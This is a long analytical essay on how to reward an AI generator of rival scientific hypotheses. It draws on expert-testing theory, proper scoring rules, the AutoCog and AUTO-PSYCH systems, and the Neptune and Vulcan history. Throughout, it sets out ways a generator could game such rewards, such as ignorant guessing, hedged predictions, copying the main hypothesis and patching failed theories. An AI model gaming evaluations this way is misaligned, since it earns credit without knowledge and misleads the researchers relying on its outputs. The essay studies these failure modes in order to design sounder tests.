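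Training a model doesn't produce a pessimist of this kind. Reinforcement learning raises a model's average score over the problems in its training set, and a disaster that never occurs there doesn't affect that average. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) proves that, for any probability distribution over the possible data and any test that is likely to pass the truth, an impostor can choose theories at random so that he is about as likely to pass as an informed expert, on a set of data sequences whose probability under that distribution is as close to 1 as he likes. If that distribution is the one that generates the training problems, a generator could in principle do the same. It might not even need to randomise, since over a varied set of urns, always naming green is as safe on average as naming a colour at random.

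The swan contract also needs unlimited data. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* shows that if the tester must stop after a fixed number of observations, however large, an impostor can give himself a high chance of passing any test that the truth would probably pass. This limit matters because a rival hypothesis usually faces only one or a few experiments. *A Nonmanipulable Test* describes a more elaborate test that an impostor is certain to fail on a much larger set of data sequences, but Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that it would probably catch him, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth.

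A tester with limited data can prevent impostors from being sure of passing if she is willing to exclude some theories in advance. Olszewski and Sandroni have her reject any theory whose forecasts stay too close to 50–50. A theory she allows passes only if it made the observed data at least K times as probable as coin-tossing would have. Suppose K is 20. A theory that gave 80% to each outcome that occurred would pass easily after ten observations, because it made the data 1.6^10, or about 110, times as probable as coin-tossing would have. But if coin tosses produced the data, no theory written in advance has more than a 1 in 20 chance of passing. Any random mixture of theories must therefore have at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing on at least one sequence, so an impostor can't be sure of passing. An informed expert with a permitted theory will probably pass once there are enough data. However,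 the tester will reject the truth whenever it is close to a coin toss.

### Experts who can learn

An economist might object that the informed expert in these models starts out knowing the exact probabilities, whereas real experts are often people who know how to find things out. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023, revised in September 2026 as *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*) define an expert as someone who can gather information before announcing a theory. They conclude that, under this definition, a simple falsifiability contract can separate experts from charlatans.

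In their example, two outcomes are possible, and everyone initially thinks they are equally likely. A charlatan has to rule one out, and his risk of a penalty is 1/2 whichever he picks, even if he picks at random. An expert can first run a pilot study and then rule out the outcome that looks less likely, which lowers his risk to 3/8.

Suppose the penalty is 16 and the pilot costs 1. The charlatan expects to lose 8 in penalties, while the expert expects to lose 7, made up of 6 in penalties and 1 for the pilot. If the tester offers a payment between 7 and 8, only the expert accepts. At 7.5, for example, the expert expects to gain 0.5 and the charlatan expects to lose 0.5.

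More generally, let K now stand for the cost of learning and ε for the amount by which learning lowers the risk of a penalty. If the penalty is d, learning saves the expert dε in expected penalties, which exceeds K when d > K/ε. The pilot has ε = 1/8 and K = 1, so a suitable payment exists for any penalty above 8. The penalty must be larger if the pilot costs more or lowers the risk by less.

This is consistent with the urn result. With two outcomes, Olszewski and Sandroni's condition u ≥ d/n would require a payment of at least 8, and the tester offers 7.5. An expert who already knew that the outcomes were equally likely would refuse the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang's expert accepts because he expects the pilot to move the odds away from even. Like the tester who excludes near-even theories, this one gives up on cases where there is little to know so that she can make the contract unprofitable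 for an ignorant expert.

Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that no contract deters charlatans at every belief they might hold. Suppose a charlatan thinks that one of the outcomes has only a 10% chance. If he forbids it, he expects to lose 1.6, so he gladly accepts a payment of 7.5. The tester could lower the payment, but any positive payment will attract a charlatan who thinks the forbidden outcome is unlikely enough. The tester therefore has to know roughly what an uninformed person would believe.

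This limit matters a lot for language models, which have enough general knowledge to recognise a safe prediction in almost any field. In the greenhouse, a generator could propose a rival that rules out the fed leaves turning blue. That rival is falsifiable, but the generator could write it without knowing anything about this greenhouse. The contract would work better where general knowledge doesn't settle the outcome and the generator can find out more, such as by running a simulation or analysing an existing dataset. Even then, the designer would have to let the generator decline without penalty, because the contract works by making refusal the better option for a generator that has learned nothing.

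### When the tester reads the rival first

All these models assume that the data arrive in the same way whatever theory the expert announces. That need not hold for rival hypotheses, because someone testing one can often read it first and then choose an experiment to look for results it rules out.

*Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* gives a small example of how much the order of moves can matter. Two yes-or-no observations give four possible histories, and the tester may use any test that passes the truth with probability at least 3/8. An impostor who knows her test can guarantee himself a chance of passing close to 3/8. Suppose instead that she knows how he randomises over theories before she picks the test. For each history there is a test that rejects a theory only if that history occurs and the theory gave it a probability below 5/8. No theory can give 5/8 or more to more than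 one history, so for at least one of the four, the chance that the impostor's theory does so is at most 1/4. The tester picks the test for that history, which reduces his guaranteed chance of passing to at most 2/8.

Keeping the test secret is less useful than it sounds. If the tester picks her test at random and the impostor knows the odds of each test, he can still guarantee almost 3/8. A generator that trains against the same tester for thousands of rounds would have many chances to learn those odds.

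The order of moves matters even more when the opponent controls the outcome. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) study forecasters who aim for calibration, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. If an opponent chooses the weather without seeing the day's forecast, the forecaster can guarantee calibration by randomising. If the opponent sees the forecast first, they can make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

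A lenient judge can undo this advantage by grouping nearby forecasts together. Foster and Hart show that the forecaster can then be calibrated even when every forecast leaks. Against the opponent just described, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. The weather then alternates too, so half the days are rainy and the forecasts, taken together, look right, even though he has learned nothing about the weather except how his opponent responds to him.

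A scientist who reads a rival hypothesis has less power than this opponent, because she chooses the experiment but not its result. Suppose there are ten urns instead of one, each with the same ten possible colours, and she has time to draw from only one urn. In each urn, 90% of the balls are one colour, and the rest are split equally among the other nine. She knows the most common colour in each urn, perhaps because the main hypothesis predicts it correctly. The payment is still 1 and the penalty is still 5.

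| What the generator forbids | Risk if the tester picks an urn blindly | Risk if she reads the rival first | Expected payoff if she reads first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random colour in every urn | 10% | 59% | −1.95 |
| A random colour in one urn only | 1% | 10% | 0.50 |
| A colour known to be rare, in every urn | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.94 |

A generator that guesses in all ten urns has a 65% chance of forbidding at least one dominant colour. The tester looks for that mistake and draws from the urn where it occurs. Random guessing now loses badly while knowledge is still rewarded, so the contract does what Popper's demand for falsifiable theories was supposed to do. Her draw is also a discriminating experiment, because the rival forbids what the main hypothesis predicts for that urn. If the main hypothesis is wrong about the urn and the rival is right, the draw will probably show it.

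The improvement depends on requiring the generator to make a claim about every urn. If it can make a claim about only one, its risk returns to 10% and guessing is profitable again. This is another reason to require predictions, as EvoSCM does.

The guesser's risk also depends on what the tester knows. If her beliefs about the dominant colours are unrelated to the truth, choosing the urn after reading the rival leaves the risk at 10%, the same as a blind draw. A tester uses the main hypothesis, or whatever else she knows, to choose a test that the rival is likely to fail. She is least able to do this in poorly understood fields, where people most need good rivals.

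Huang and colleagues describe a working system, POPPER, in which the tester moves second, because the model that designs the experiments reads the hypothesis first. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, so a designer would have to reverse it to use it against a rival. It is doubtful that current systems would target a rival well. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that an agent often doesn't know which experiment would distinguish its hypothesis from its rivals until someone has supplied much of the design. It also finds that almost no system has an independent check for confounded comparisons, in which several things change at once and the agent credits the result to one of them. A tester that used a confounded experiment against a rival could refute it, or fail to refute it, for the wrong reason.

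A contract can also make the rival compete directly with the main hypothesis. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) have two experts forecast the same event and pay each one his own accuracy score minus the other's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert always expects at least the bonus. An impostor may be facing an expert who knows the truth, in which case he expects to lose money, so he refuses the contract if he judges it by the worst case. Unlike the swan contract, this one works with a single observation.

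The contract has a loophole. If both experts give the same forecast, their scores cancel and each collects the bonus, as Barreras and Riascos acknowledge. A generator can see the main hypothesis before it writes a rival, so it could copy the main hypothesis's prediction and collect the bonus. Removing the bonus would leave a copier with nothing, but an informed rival that honestly agreed with the main hypothesis would also get nothing. That might be acceptable, since a rival is meant to disagree about something.

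### Falsifiability as an entry requirement

Olszewski and Sandroni's conclusion is weaker for rival hypotheses when the tester chooses the experiment after seeing them, because an ignorant generator can no longer count on its guesses going untested. The conclusion still holds if the experiment is already fixed, or if the tester doesn't know enough to choose one that tests those guesses. These theorems are about people who sign contracts, so they apply to trained models only by analogy. The urn argument carries over fairly well, since a random guess has the same odds whether a person or a model makes it.

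These results don't justify dropping the requirement that theories be falsifiable. If a rival permits every result, the tester can't refute it, so her second move is useless without the requirement. In the urn contract, a theory that allows every colour earns nothing. But meeting the requirement isn't evidence that a rival's author knows something.

Automated systems may not enforce even this much. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that systems that test for falsifiability tend to check surface form, such as whether a hypothesis is specific and falsifiable in principle, so they let through hypotheses that "read as scientific but encode no implicit experiment". The impostor's block theory would pass such a check because it states exactly which sequences it forbids and when, and someone could refute it at any time.

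A generator can also evade testing by doubting everything. *Claim Validation* (2014) considers experts who forecast whether a general claim, such as that all swans are white, will hold. They can strategically avoid rejection if the contract lets them stay sceptical however much evidence there is, but the tester can catch them if it requires them to conclude that a claim with enough evidence is probably true. A generator uses the same strategy when it offers a rival hypothesis that is only the possibility that the main one may yet fail. To apply the same remedy, the designer would have to specify in advance how much evidence obliges the generator to concede.

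## Two theories of human choice scored on their predictions

A rival theory can be falsifiable and still be an ignorant guess, because it only has to forbid some outcome. A stricter test is to require a probability for every outcome and measure how far those probabilities were from what happened. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that tests theories of human decision-making this way.

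In AutoCog, two language-model agents each advocate a theory of how people choose between products. Each agent designs an experiment that should favour its own theory, and the system pays people online to take part. Another agent then revises or replaces the theory that predicted participants' choices less well. Theories survive through selection within this loop. Nobody trained the underlying model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a reward for theories that last, although the prompts tell the revising agent how the system decides which attempts to keep.

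### Theories that run as programs

Participants choose between two fictitious products, A and B, after seeing how several experts rated them. Each expert has a stated validity, which is the probability that the expert's rating points to the product's true quality. Psychologists have three well-known theories of how people use such ratings:

- Take-the-best: people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product and ignore the rest.
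- Tallying: people count how many experts prefer each product.
- Weighted-additive: people multiply each rating by the expert's validity and add up the results.

AutoCog stores a theory as a short English description and a program that takes the ratings and returns the probability that a person will choose each product. The program also specifies a range for each adjustable quantity, such as how often people answer at random. AutoCog works out a theory's predictions by simulating many people, drawing new values from those ranges for each one.

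Like EvoSCM's causal models, each program has to make a prediction for every experiment, so it can't be a rival that predicts nothing. AutoCog also scores each theory on every experiment so far, including those the opposing agent designed.

With each experiment, the agent supplies a metric, a number calculated from people's choices, such as the share that agree with take-the-best when tallying predicts the opposite. Before recruiting anyone, the system simulates both theories and checks whether 25 participants would probably be enough to tell the theories apart on that metric. This favours experiments that can distinguish the theories but doesn't guarantee them, because the system runs the last attempt if every attempt fails the check.

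An arbiter, which is the same model with a different prompt, compares the results with both theories' predictions. It can order a new program for an existing description or a new theory. The revising agent gets up to ten attempts. The system keeps an attempt only if it brings the predicted metrics closer to the observed ones, on average, across all experiments.

Jagadish and colleagues first tried the loop on simulated participants whose strategy they knew. They left the true strategy out of the starting theories, but after five cycles the better of the two surviving theories matched it almost exactly. The loop also recovered odd strategies, such as repeating the previous answer whatever the ratings were. It found that strategy in all three runs with the agents' own experiments and in none of the three with random ones. When the simulated choices were pure noise, the loop settled on a theory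 that people guess, which Olszewski and Sandroni's ban on near-even forecasts would have excluded.

### The cost of a hedged prediction

A well-chosen score can allow hedged predictions (those close to 50–50) while still penalizing anyone who hedges despite knowing better. One such score is squared error, the square of the gap between the prediction and the observed rate. If 90% of people choose B, predicting 0.9 gives an error of 0, predicting 0.5 gives 0.4² = 0.16, and predicting 0.1 gives 0.8² = 0.64.

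A forecaster may know only that the rate is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Predicting 0.5 brings a penalty of 0.16 either way, while predicting 0.9 brings a penalty of 0 half the time and 0.64 the other half, or 0.32 on average. This forecaster does best on average by predicting 0.5, which is also the honest answer. A forecaster who knows the rate can avoid any penalty, and no prediction lets the less informed forecaster match that on average.

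Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty in this way a proper scoring rule. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents it as a game in which you quote probabilities, learn the outcome, and receive a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if quoting your real beliefs gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other quote gives a higher one. The strict version is the useful one here, because a rule that gave every rival the same reward would still be proper, even though knowing more wouldn't increase a rival's reward.

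Squared error also works for single events, where nobody can observe a rate. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces it to Brier, who in 1950 was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't "play". If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). *Foresight Arena* (2026) notes that this is lowest only when p equals q, and that the remaining q(1 − q) is unavoidable. When q is 0.9, the expected squared error is 0.09 for an informed forecaster who says 0.9 and 0.25 for a hedger who says 0.5.

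Some natural-looking scores lack this property. *Forecasting* (2020) gives the example of the linear score, which equals the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If q is 0.9, this score averages 0.1 + 0.8p, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 90% does best by forecasting 100%.

Forecasters often use "hedging" in a narrower sense. In *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019), it means issuing a forecast you don't believe because its expected score is higher. A proper score makes this pointless. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) distinguishes this practice from altering a forecasting system after the forecast and the outcome are known. Altering the system resembles patching a theory, and a tester has to prevent it by means other than proper scoring, such as recording predictions in advance.

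A pass mark removes much of the benefit of squared error. Suppose a forecaster has good but imperfect information, which gives a 90% chance that 90% of people will choose B and a 10% chance that only 10% will. A rival passes if its squared error is at most 0.2.

| Prediction | Error if 90% choose B | Error if 10% choose B | Average error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 100% |
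| 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.518 | 0.058 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.064 | 90% |

The forecaster's honest estimate, 0.82, has the lowest average error of the three. 0.5 has the highest, but it does best under the pass mark because it can't fail. A survival rule that eliminated only theories that ruled out the observed result would be even more lenient, and all three would survive.

Rewarding a rival only when it beats the main hypothesis creates a different problem. If the main hypothesis predicts 0.82, a rival that predicts 0.9 beats it 90% of the time, even though the rival's average error is higher. Basing the reward on the difference between the two scores, as Barreras and Riascos do, preserves the incentive to be honest.

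### A tie between a bold theory and a cautious one

AutoCog's second run with human participants shows that a hedged theory can tie with a bolder one even under squared error. The ratings were whole numbers from 0 to a maximum that the agents chose. Over five cycles, the system ran ten experiments with 25 people each. It started with two theories, take-the-best and tallying, discarded both within the first two cycles, and finished with two others.

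Under the diminishing-returns theory, each extra point on a rating matters less than the one before, so a step from 0 to 1 counts for more than a step from 4 to 5. People then weight each adjusted rating by the expert's validity and add up the results. Under the threshold theory, people treat each rating as good enough or not, then add up the validities of the experts whose ratings were good enough.

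The threshold and diminishing-returns theories both averaged a squared error of 0.0180 over the ten experiments. Take-the-best and tallying did much worse, at 0.1283 and 0.1480. The threshold theory's predictions correlated slightly better with people's choices, at 0.80 to 0.77, but the difference was well within the noise. Jagadish and colleagues then plotted the predictions. Of the threshold theory's 134 predictions, 72 (54%) lay between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 27 (20%) for the diminishing-returns theory. They concluded that the threshold theory's correlation was misleading and chose the diminishing-returns theory.

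Their objection to the correlation is sound, because correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not how far they move. If people choose B 10%, 50% and 90% of the time on three pairs of products, a theory that predicts 46%, 50% and 54% has a perfect correlation of 1 but a poor average squared error of 0.086.

But squared error had already penalized the threshold theory for its cautious predictions, and the two theories still tied, so the diminishing-returns theory must have lost as much elsewhere. Squared error penalizes predictions equally for being too cautious or too bold by the same amount. If 62% of people choose B, predicting 50% and predicting 74% both give a squared error of 0.0144. The scores therefore gave no reason to think the diminishing-returns theory more accurate. A better reason to choose it is Popper's argument that when two theories have equal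 records, the one that makes riskier predictions is more worth testing. In this run, people had to make that judgement by looking at plots.

The published program may explain why the threshold theory's predictions were so cautious. It draws each simulated person's threshold from the range 0 to 10. On a scale that stops at 5, a person with a threshold above 5 finds no rating good enough, sees the two products as equal and chooses at random. If the thresholds are drawn evenly, this happens to half the simulated people. The program also has each person answer at random up to half the time. Together, these choices keep its predictions on such a scale between about 31% and 69%, however strongly the ratings favor one product. Nothing suggests that the agent made the theory vague on purpose. The wide range may have been a convenient choice for experiments with different scales.

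Jagadish and colleagues calculated squared error only for their own evaluation. The loop itself compared theories on the agents' metrics, which need not penalise hedging. Suppose people choose B 90% of the time on one pair and 10% on another, and the metric is the overall share of B. A theory that predicts 50–50 on both pairs matches it perfectly. The system favours metrics that separate the two current theories, which makes such a metric less likely, but it doesn't require a proper score.

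The researchers also tried a fixed measure of the distance between choice patterns. In three runs with this measure, the loop never recovered the strategy of repeating the previous answer, though it had recovered it every time with the agents' metrics. A rigid score can therefore miss differences that a tailored one picks up. But the fixed measure wasn't simply squared error, so the comparison doesn't show that a proper score would do worse.

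### New predictions for new participants

Jagadish and colleagues followed the second run with a preregistered study, posting their hypotheses and analysis code before they collected any data. In the first test, 50 people chose between products for which the diminishing-returns theory and an older theory predicted opposite choices. Their choices matched the diminishing-returns theory 63% of the time when the older theory was weighted-additive, 68% when it was tallying and 63% when it was take-the-best.

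The other two tests used a separate group of 100 people. One compared an advantage at the low end of the scale with an equal advantage at the high end. In one example, four experts rate A at 1, 4, 2 and 2, and B at 0, 5, 2 and 2. The theory predicts that people will prefer A, because the step from 0 to 1 matters more than the step from 4 to 5. People chose the option with the low-end advantage 58.2% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 62.1%).

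The last test raised all the ratings by the same amount, which should weaken people's preferences if extra points matter less when ratings are already high. The share who chose the target option fell from 77.4% to 74.5%. This 2.9-point drop passed the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.036), but its two-sided 95% interval includes zero (−0.3 to 6.1 points), so it is only weak evidence for the prediction.

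The first test left out the most important rival, the threshold theory, which had tied with the winner while tallying and take-the-best had already lost by a wide margin. The low-end test helps make up for that omission. In the example, a person whose threshold is between 0 and 1 prefers A, a person whose threshold is between 4 and 5 prefers B, and everyone else sees no difference. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the first two experts are equally reliable, the program predicts 50%. The observed 58.2% is evidence against it, provided the other trials were built in a similar way.

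It doesn't count against the English description of the threshold theory, which leaves open where people's thresholds lie. A program that drew them from 0 to 3 would predict a majority for A, just as the diminishing-returns theory does.

### Flexible theories and averaged predictions

AutoCog's first run with human participants produced a theory that can imitate all three older ones. The ratings in this run were only 0 or 1, and the starting theories were take-the-best and weighted-additive. In the winning theory, people weight each expert by the expert's validity raised to a power that differs from person to person.

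Suppose four experts have validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first recommends A and the other three recommend B. With an exponent of 0, every expert counts equally and B wins by 3 to 1, as in tallying. With an exponent of 1, B wins by 2.1 to 0.9, as in the weighted-additive rule. With an exponent of 10, the first expert outweighs the rest and A wins by 0.35 to 0.14, as in take-the-best. A researcher who could pick each person's exponent after seeing the choice could explain either one.

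AutoCog draws an exponent for each simulated person from the declared range, here 0 to 10, instead of fitting one to each real person. The theory's prediction is the average over the simulated people. If the program draws all its quantities evenly from their ranges, it predicts that roughly 45% of people will choose A in this example. If only 10% did, the squared error would be about 0.12. The theory is penalized for its flexibility because averaging produces a hedged prediction. Bayesian statisticians restrain flexible hypotheses in a similar way, by averaging over adjustable quantities.

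This restraint is incomplete, because the revising agent writes the ranges and can change them after seeing the results. The critic's prompt lists "tightening / widening parameter ranges" among the permitted adjustments. The loop can therefore fit ranges to the data, even though it never fits parameters to individual participants. In one example with simulated participants, the surviving theory's upper limit on random answers rose from 50% to 100% after coin tosses replaced half the answers. This change was a sensible response to noisy data. The tuning is limited because one set of ranges has to work for every experiment so far, and new participants test it again in the next cycle.

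Jagadish and colleagues also applied the winning theory to data from outside the run, using choices from a study published in 2014. Its squared error was 0.0377, compared with 0.0537 for weighted-additive, the best of the three older theories. The flexible theory had apparently captured something real, although its error was about four times the 0.0097 in its own run. Some of that increase may be due to differences between the studies.

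AutoCog doesn't score parsimony. A similar system, described in *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), gives it a small weight. That system studies which sequences of coin flips strike people as more random. Early versions kept producing models that combined many rules of thumb without expressing any particular hypothesis. Nobody had trained the generator to make its theories survive, so a generator can evidently drift towards catch-all theories without that reward.

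The researchers responded by telling the agent that each model must represent one distinct hypothesis. They also deducted 0.05 points per line of code from each model's score, which was based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to choices left out of the fitting. This penalty is very small, since a hundred extra lines would have lowered the best model's score by 5 points, and it beat the runner-up by 28 on the data from all their experiments.

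Counting lines or adjustable quantities is a crude way to measure flexibility. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measured it directly by checking how closely a theory could fit random data sets that obeyed only basic rules, such as that people prefer more money to less. One version of prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk, has only three adjustable quantities but fitted most of the random data well. A model of how people play simple games fitted random data badly and real data much better, which suggests that it captures a real regularity.

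*Parsimony in Model Selection* (2020) similarly warns that a model may fit better only because it tends to fit any data better, and notes that a model with more adjustable parameters can be less flexible than one with fewer. Jagadish and colleagues count their first winner's small number of parameters in its favour, but they don't appear to have checked how well it fits invented data. Before the experiment, an adjudicator could run this test on any rival written as a program. The result would show how much the rival rules out, regardless of how precise its wording sounds.

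### The gap between words and code

All these checks apply to the program, but people usually remember and repeat the description. Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that AutoCog verifies that a program runs and predicts the data, but not that it matches the verbal theory attached to it. A precise program can have a vague description. In the greenhouse, a generator could attach "several interacting stresses" to a program that predicts that 80% of the fed plants will turn green. If 80% do, the program has passed a real test, but the description deserves no credit because it would have suited any other program just as well.

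AutoCog's procedure can preserve a description in this way. When the arbiter orders a new program for an existing theory, the description stays word for word, so in principle it could survive any number of failed programs. The arbiter's instructions discourage this by stating that a new theory is often better than a new program. A designer who wanted a firmer rule could extend Popper's rule about changed definitions to changed programs.

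The gap can also hurt a good theory. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026) describes a forerunner of AutoCog in which agents defend theories of how people learn categories. After each result, an agent may revise its program's settings and its supporting assumptions. The researchers generated data from each of three known theories and tested whether the system could identify the source. It always did when the data had no noise. Once more than 10% of the answers were random, it could no longer identify the theory that people learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions, though it still identified one of the other theories when 40% were random.

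Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the component that writes the programs is biased towards the other two theories. A true description can therefore lose because its program expresses it badly, so when a program fails, an adjudicator has to ask whether a better one could be written from the same description.

Even a faithful program may not settle which explanation is right. Prystawski and colleagues ran their system three times with human participants. In two runs, the winning theories were that people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. In the third, the winning theory was that people judge how likely it is that a fair coin, rather than a more regular process, produced the sequence. The theories' predictions typically differed by no more than about 9 percentage points. The prototype theories gained a clear lead once the researchers pooled the choices from all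 three runs.

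## Three attempts to save Newton's theory of gravity

AutoCog's revising agent tries to repair theories that predict badly. A generator rewarded for survival would have an incentive to repair its rival hypotheses too. Popper distrusted most such repairs, but some are right. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed two planets straying from the paths that Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and they tried to save the theory. One attempt led to the discovery of Neptune, another led observers to look for a planet that doesn't exist, and a third altered Newton's law by an amount chosen to fit the observations. Newton's theory was the main hypothesis at the time, not a rival, but a generator could defend a rival in the same ways.

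### Neptune, Vulcan and Hall's exponent

The French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of the future positions of Uranus in 1821, and the planet soon strayed from them. Bouvard suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England used the discrepancies to calculate where such a planet would have to be. Le Verrier sent his result in a letter to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received it in September 1846 and found Neptune that night, within 1° of the predicted position.

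The motion of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory combined with the list of known planets. The mistake was in the list, but a ban on adding anything to a theory in trouble would have made astronomers keep the list and reject the theory. They would also have had no reason to search the part of the sky where Neptune was. Le Verrier's proposal of another planet was risky, because planets stay close to a single circle around the sky, and a blind guess along it would land within 1° of Neptune only about once in 180 tries.

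The other problem was Mercury, whose perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, give this movement as 5,599 arcseconds a century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A slow wobble of Earth's axis accounts for 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets for 531, which leaves about 43 unexplained.

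In 1859 Le Verrier tried the solution that had worked for Uranus and proposed that an unseen planet or belt of small bodies circled the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. That December an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier questioned him, calculated an orbit of just under 20 days and announced a new planet, Vulcan. Another astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, said that he had been watching the Sun at the same moment through a telescope twice as powerful as Lescarbault's and had seen nothing.

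Le Verrier then predicted dates on which Vulcan would cross the Sun again. When it failed to appear, he adjusted the orbit and predicted new dates. Two experienced observers reported objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but the positions they reported didn't agree. Astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the area around the Sun during three more eclipses, and in 1908 they declared the question closed.

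In 1859 Vulcan seemed as credible as Neptune had before its discovery in 1846. The same astronomer had inferred both planets from the same law by the same method, and observers could test both. A reward for survival would have favoured Vulcan, which doesn't exist. The test of Neptune ended in a single night, whereas Vulcan would have earned its proposer a reward for every failed search over nearly fifty years. A small object is hard to see in the Sun's glare, and an astronomer could blame each missed crossing on a slightly wrong orbit.

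In 1894, the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested changing the law instead. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Hall proposed an exponent slightly larger than 2, say 2 + ε. Jefferys and Berger credit the idea to Simon Newcomb, who took it up in 1895.

The size of ε follows from Mercury's motion. With an exponent of 2 + ε, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about 180° × ε, or 648,000 × ε arcseconds, on each trip around the Sun. Mercury makes about 415 trips a century. To get 43 arcseconds a century, ε must be 43 ÷ (648,000 × 415), or about 0.00000016. Nothing in Newton's theory suggested this number, and Hall could have chosen a different one to fit an unexplained motion of 20 or 80 arcseconds.

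Hall chose his exponent only to fit Mercury's orbit, but his law could then be tested on everything else in orbit. The Moon circles Earth about 1,337 times a century, so under Hall's law the point of its orbit closest to Earth should advance by an extra 140 arcseconds or so in that time. In 1903 the mathematician Ernest Brown found that the Moon's observed motion was inconsistent with this extra advance.

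### What makes an addition acceptable

Popper's rule that an added hypothesis must make a theory forbid more is hard to apply, and *Cosmology and convention* discusses a difficulty raised by the philosopher Ingvar Johansson. Scientists normally add a hypothesis because an observation seems to have refuted the theory, and the addition allows that observation. The theory then forbids one thing fewer than before, so it forbids less overall unless the addition forbids something new. The paper uses a simpler test instead, which is whether the addition could itself be refuted.

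Neptune, Vulcan and Hall's exponent all pass this test. The claim that an unseen body somewhere near the Sun is disturbing Mercury fails it unless its author says how large the body is or where to look. The same distinction applies to dark matter, the modern counterpart of Vulcan. The bare claim that dark matter particles exist is as impossible to refute as the "unknown pathogen" in the greenhouse. But *Cosmology and convention* points out that if these particles explain how the Milky Way rotates, some of them must be passing through laboratories on Earth at roughly known speeds, so physicists can build detectors for them.

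Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and a colleague of Popper's in London, thought that testability was not enough. In a 1970 essay, he imagined a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. A physicist proposes that an unseen planet is responsible. Astronomers build a larger telescope and find nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of dust hides the planet. A satellite finds no dust, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Each addition can be tested, and each fails, yet the physicist never has to give up Newton's theory.

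A generator could follow this pattern indefinitely while obeying Popper's rule at every step. Lakatos therefore also required that some predictions succeed, and called a change to a theory progressive if it predicts a new fact and observation then confirms at least part of the prediction. A series of changes that only catches up with the known facts is degenerating. The Neptune hypothesis was progressive. The Vulcan hypothesis and Hall's exponent also led to new predictions, but none of them came true.

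Popper's rule could not distinguish Neptune from Vulcan, and Lakatos's could do so only after the searches were over. Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, argued that a standard like Lakatos's gives scientists no practical advice unless it has a time limit, and that any limit would be arbitrary. Astronomers took 25 years to get from Bouvard's tables to Neptune. With a 20-year limit, they would have stopped the fruitless search for Vulcan, but they would also have given up on Neptune before finding it.

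Lakatos could accept this because he was mainly assessing the history of science and did not claim that scientists must drop a degenerating theory. A reward designer can't wait indefinitely to see how a theory turns out, because the generator has to be rewarded at some point. One option is to reward an addition only when one of its own predictions comes true. Le Verrier would have been rewarded for Neptune in 1846 and never for Vulcan. But a generator that proposed a planet in 180 places along the circle would probably be rewarded too, so a sensible reward has to depend on how unlikely the success was beforehand.

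### Einstein's fixed prediction against an adjustable one

Bayesian statisticians measure this with the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under a hypothesis, averaged over the possible values of its adjustable quantities. Each value is weighted by how probable it was considered before anyone saw the data. Jefferys and Berger introduce the idea with a friend who likes practical jokes and offers to toss a coin. Five heads in a row have a probability of 1 if the coin has two heads and 1/32 if it is fair. The ratio of these probabilities, called the Bayes factor, is 32 in favour of the two-headed coin.

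An adjustable hypothesis could be that the coin is bent and comes up heads with some unknown probability p. Setting p to 1 after the tosses would make it match the two-headed hypothesis exactly. The marginal likelihood prevents this by averaging the probability of five heads, p⁵, over every value of p. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely before the tosses, the average is 1/6, so the Bayes factor is 6 in favour of the two-headed hypothesis.

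Jefferys and Berger apply the same reasoning to Mercury, as an astronomer might have in the early 1920s. Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, implied that Mercury's perihelion should advance by a definite amount that depends only on known quantities such as the strength of gravity and the speed of light. Its competitor is a "fudged" Newtonian theory, in which an adjustable term, such as Hall's ε, can produce almost any advance.

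The measurement comes from a 1921 paper by Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who argued against relativity. He gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 ± 1.4 arcseconds a century. Jefferys and Berger take 1.4 to be a "probable error", an older measure equal to about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and convert it to a standard deviation of 2.0. They assume that measurement errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

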